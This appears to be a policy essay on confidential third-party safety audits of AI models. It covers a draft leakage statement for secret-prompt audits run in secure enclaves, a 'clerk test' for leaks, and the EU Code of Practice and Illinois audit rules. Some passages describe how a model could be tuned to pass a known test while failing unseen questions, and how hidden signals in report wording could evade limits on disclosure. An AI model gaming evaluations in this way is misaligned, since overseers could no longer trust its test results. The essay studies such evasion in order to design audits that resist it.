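For the audit with 1,000 secret prompts, run in a secure enclave, the statement could read as follows.

1. Model. The developer submits the model whose commitment it published on 1 March, with the settings that its customers will use.
2. Test. The auditor submits 1,000 prompts and a scoring program. It has published commitments to both, and a reviewer whom both sides accept has checked them in confidence.
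3. Result. The auditor learns "pass" (at most 20 unsafe answers) or "fail", and tells the developer within five working days. Either may publish the result.
4. Other things the auditor may learn. The date of the run, and the model's size rounded up to one of eight classes.
5. Other things the developer may learn. The date of the run, the general subject of the test, the number of prompts and the maximum length of a prompt.
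6. Everything else. Neither side may learn anything that it couldn't have worked out from its own submission, the items listed for it and what it knew before.
7. Assumptions. Clause 6 relies on the enclave's chip, on the software whose hash both sides have approved, and on a cloud operator that works for neither side. If either side hears of a flaw in any of these, it tells the other within 24 hours, and runs stop until both agree to resume.
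8. Total. All auditors together may use 20 bits on this model and its updates this year. A run can end in a pass, a fail, a stop by the developer or a stop by the auditor, so each run costs two bits.
9. Stopped runs. Anyone who publishes a result also publishes how many earlier runs stopped and who stopped them.
10. Changes. Both sides must agree to any change in writing and publish it.

Answer lengths appear on neither of the short lists in clauses 4 and 5, so the enclave has to hide them. If the developer finds that too burdensome, it can propose adding answer lengths to clause 4, and the auditor can object if the lengths would also reach the developer.

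Clause 8 allows ten runs. This limit also protects the prompts if the auditor reuses them, since ten runs can give the developer at most 20 bits of information about the prompts. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that adding noise to the pass mark allows a much higher limit, with n test cases serving for roughly n² models. But the constants in the theorem are large. Its formula requires about six million test cases to tell models ten percentage points above the pass mark from models ten points below it, with a 10% chance of any error. An auditor with 1,000 prompts is therefore better off with a low limit on runs.

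### Could a clerk have written this?

Clause 6 states the simulation-based definition in plain words and leads to a practical test. The test is whether a clerk could have written the auditor's report using only what the auditor may have: the prompts, the scoring program, the items in clauses 3 and 4, the record of stopped runs and the auditor's notes from before the audit.

Suppose the report reads: "On 12 March the model passed our test of 1,000 prompts about chemical weapons, with at most 20 unsafe answers. The developer had stopped one earlier run. The model is in the 64 to 128 billion parameter size class." The clerk has all of this information, so the report is acceptable.

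Now suppose it reads: "The model passed comfortably. It refused most requests in a sentence or two but took longer over nerve agents." The clerk could only guess at these details. The verdict is the same for 0 unsafe answers as for 20, so to write "comfortably" the auditor must have learned something about the count. The lengths and times aren't on its list either.

A report that fails the test doesn't show where the information came from. The enclave may have leaked it, one of the developer's employees may have disclosed it, or the auditor may have made it up. But the developer now has a specific question to ask, which it would not have had under a clause about "confidential information".

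The same test works for a machine's log. Suppose the developer's network equipment records 1,000 encrypted messages from the auditor, all of the same size and sent at intervals set by the software. A clerk who knows the number of prompts and their maximum length could produce an equally convincing log from random bytes. If message size varied with prompt length, the clerk couldn't do this, because clause 5 gives the developer only the maximum length. The developer would then learn more from the log than the clause allows.

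Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an auditor may have learned the exact count and not reported it. The auditor could also hide a message in the report's wording, for example by writing "met the standard" when there were fewer than ten unsafe answers and "passed" otherwise. A fixed report template would prevent this. A few clean logs also can't prove that no cheater could extract more, so the parties still need a security proof or an inspection of the enclave's software.

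The parties may also disagree about what the auditor already knew. Before the audit, the auditor can write down what it believes about the model and publish a commitment to the notes. If a dispute arises, it can open the commitment to a judge or arbitrator.

### Warheads, deleted data and a census

Cryptographers have proposed definitions of this kind for public policy before. In arms control, an inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead while its owner wants to keep the design secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which Buchsbaum and colleagues cite as the closest work to their own.

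The method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host sends neutrons through each of them, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. It might load 2,000 where 3,000 neutrons should get through, and 4,000 where 1,000 should get through. With a genuine warhead, every detector ends up at about 5,000. The inspector could have produced these readings, including their random variation, without any measurement, so they reveal nothing about the design.

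A host with a fake warhead could try loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors goes behind which object. A host that has prepared one set for the genuine warhead and one for the fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, but no known treaty uses it. It also depends on the reference warhead being genuine, much as an AI audit depends on the developer submitting the right model.

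Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) addressed a different area of law, data deletion, in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. European law gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, but what counts as deletion is less clear. The paper compares the real world, in which someone gives a company data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world in which that person never contacted the company. Deletion is complete if nobody can use what the company still holds and what everyone else has seen to tell the two worlds apart.

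This definition requires more than erasing a record. A database that stores customers in order of arrival fails if deleting a record leaves a gap, because the gap shows that somebody was there. A company that has passed the data on to others also fails, unless it can reverse the transfer. Garg and colleagues describe ways to build systems that meet the definition. They present the definition as something the law could require, not as a reading of existing law, and no legislature appears to have adopted it.

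Differential privacy has advanced further into official use, since the US Census Bureau used it to protect results from the 2020 census. For the data used to draw electoral districts, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61, at which the formal guarantee alone is very weak. The Bureau had adopted an exact definition but still faced a difficult choice about how much to disclose. Parties to an audit would face the same choice in clause 8, although they can adopt the definition by mutual consent, without a treaty or a new law.

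### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess the risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way to comply, and gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement was due to begin.

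The Code's final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, provides for "adequate access", including activations, gradients and token scores "as appropriate". People often describe this standard as "appropriate" access instead. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what the standard means in practice.

The Code protects secrets on both sides. Outside evaluators must have security procedures and must agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need access to it. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. This protects the auditor's prompts better than an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, which mainly benefits the developer. But unless some technology hides the prompts, the auditor has to trust the developer to comply.

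The protection is weaker for tests run after a model's release. Developers may then store and analyse the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but may not train their models on the inputs or outputs without permission. A developer could argue that these rules let it study an auditor's prompts and build a separate filter against them, which would make the test almost as unfit for reuse as training on it would.

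Under the Code, one way a developer can show that an evaluation is reproducible is to release test data and code securely to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. A leakage statement under the Code would therefore also need a list of what the regulator may learn.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028.

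This auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. The audit could still cover a confidential evaluation indirectly, because the plan must describe how the company uses third parties to assess those risks, and the auditor could check whether the company did what it described.

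The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. It must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows.

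The audit provisions don't protect an auditor's secret tests from the developer. They require the report to describe the audit's methods, and the developer receives the report. The Act does exempt the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if the papers reach the state authorities. An auditor that wanted to keep its prompts secret for reuse would have to protect them by contract.

A full leakage statement would suit such an audit poorly, because no one can write down in advance what an auditor may learn from reading a company's internal documents. The clerk's test could still help with the published report. If the parties agree on a list of what the public may learn, they can check each sentence of the report against it instead of arguing about every redaction from scratch.

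### Could a court apply it?

Copyright cases offer a response to lawyers who may object that no judge can decide whether two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable, because courts have dealt with a similar question there. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying its processors' microcode, the low-level program that carries out a chip's instructions. NEC had an outside programmer write microcode for the same purpose without seeing Intel's. His version also resembled Intel's in places, and the judge treated this as strong evidence that the hardware, not copying, explained the similarities. The judge's question was very close to asking what a clerk with only the permitted items could have written.

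Expert witnesses would still have to explain the logs. The plain-language statement might also differ from the formal program in some details, so the contract should specify which one prevails. Remedies are a harder problem because a court can't make an auditor forget how many layers a model has. It can award damages, but the loss from that one fact would be difficult to value.

A precise leakage statement also doesn't make the safety judgement more objective, so it wouldn't have answered TechNet's complaint about Illinois's SB 315. When legislators debated the bill, the industry group said that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

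### Could it make audits too narrow?

A developer could use a precise list to keep the auditor away from anything embarrassing. It could offer only a one-word verdict on a test it expects to pass and treat any further question as an attempted breach. Bucknall and colleagues note that auditors have little bargaining power while audits are voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information.

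This is a serious risk because the draft statement limits how much the auditor learns but lets the parties make the test as small as they like. The remedy is for someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or standards body, to publish the minimum that an auditor must receive for each kind of claim. The parties could then negotiate only about additions. The Code's list of activations, gradients and scores is a start, although the words "as appropriate" leave much open to interpretation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define the metrics themselves and be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. To allow for this, the statement could let the auditor ask the reviewer for more access during the audit and require the parties to publish any refusal.

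Regulators could also set the minimum too high. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and seriously compromise model security.

Publishing the statement would also help, because under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, a narrow audit and a thorough one may produce the same press release. If the statement is public, readers can see that the auditor received only one word and did not see any answers.

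### Should the developer see the test?

Buchsbaum and colleagues prove a general version of the Volkswagen problem. For any finite test the maker knows, some model gets every test question right and every other question wrong.

Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write the details of a secret test into a contract or a regulation. The developer must agree to a test it hasn't read, and the public can't judge whether the test was any good. If the model is also secret, the auditor can't tailor the test to make that model fail, but it can still set a test that is too hard for every model. They leave the problem of ensuring an honest test to later research.

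Bucknall and colleagues find the case for public scrutiny compelling, but reply that it doesn't require every test to be public. An accreditation body could approve auditors that meet its standard. Secrecy could also vary by subject, with more openness in less sensitive areas than in those that affect national security.

Another option is to publish tests once they are no longer in use. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe how the SAT, an American college entrance exam, tested 1.8 million students in 2017 with only seven versions, each used on a single date. An auditor could similarly retire its prompts after a few audits and publish them. Readers could then check them against the commitment made before the first audit, though only after the audits that used them. Prompts that contain dangerous information about weapons could not be published, so the public would have to rely on the reviewer,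 whose mistakes could stay hidden for years.

When the auditor hides its prompts from the developer, it also loses some of the developer's help. Bucknall and colleagues would make up for this by giving the auditor more access and information, but the developer can give much of its help without seeing the prompts. Before the run, it can explain which settings and tools bring out the model's full abilities and where earlier versions failed.

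Helping the developer is harder after a failure, when it may suspect that the scoring program made mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. In a confidential audit, the reviewer could recheck the unsafe answers in private, provided the statement lists this disclosure. The auditor could also release a few failed prompts so that the developer can fix the problem, then replace those prompts before the next test.
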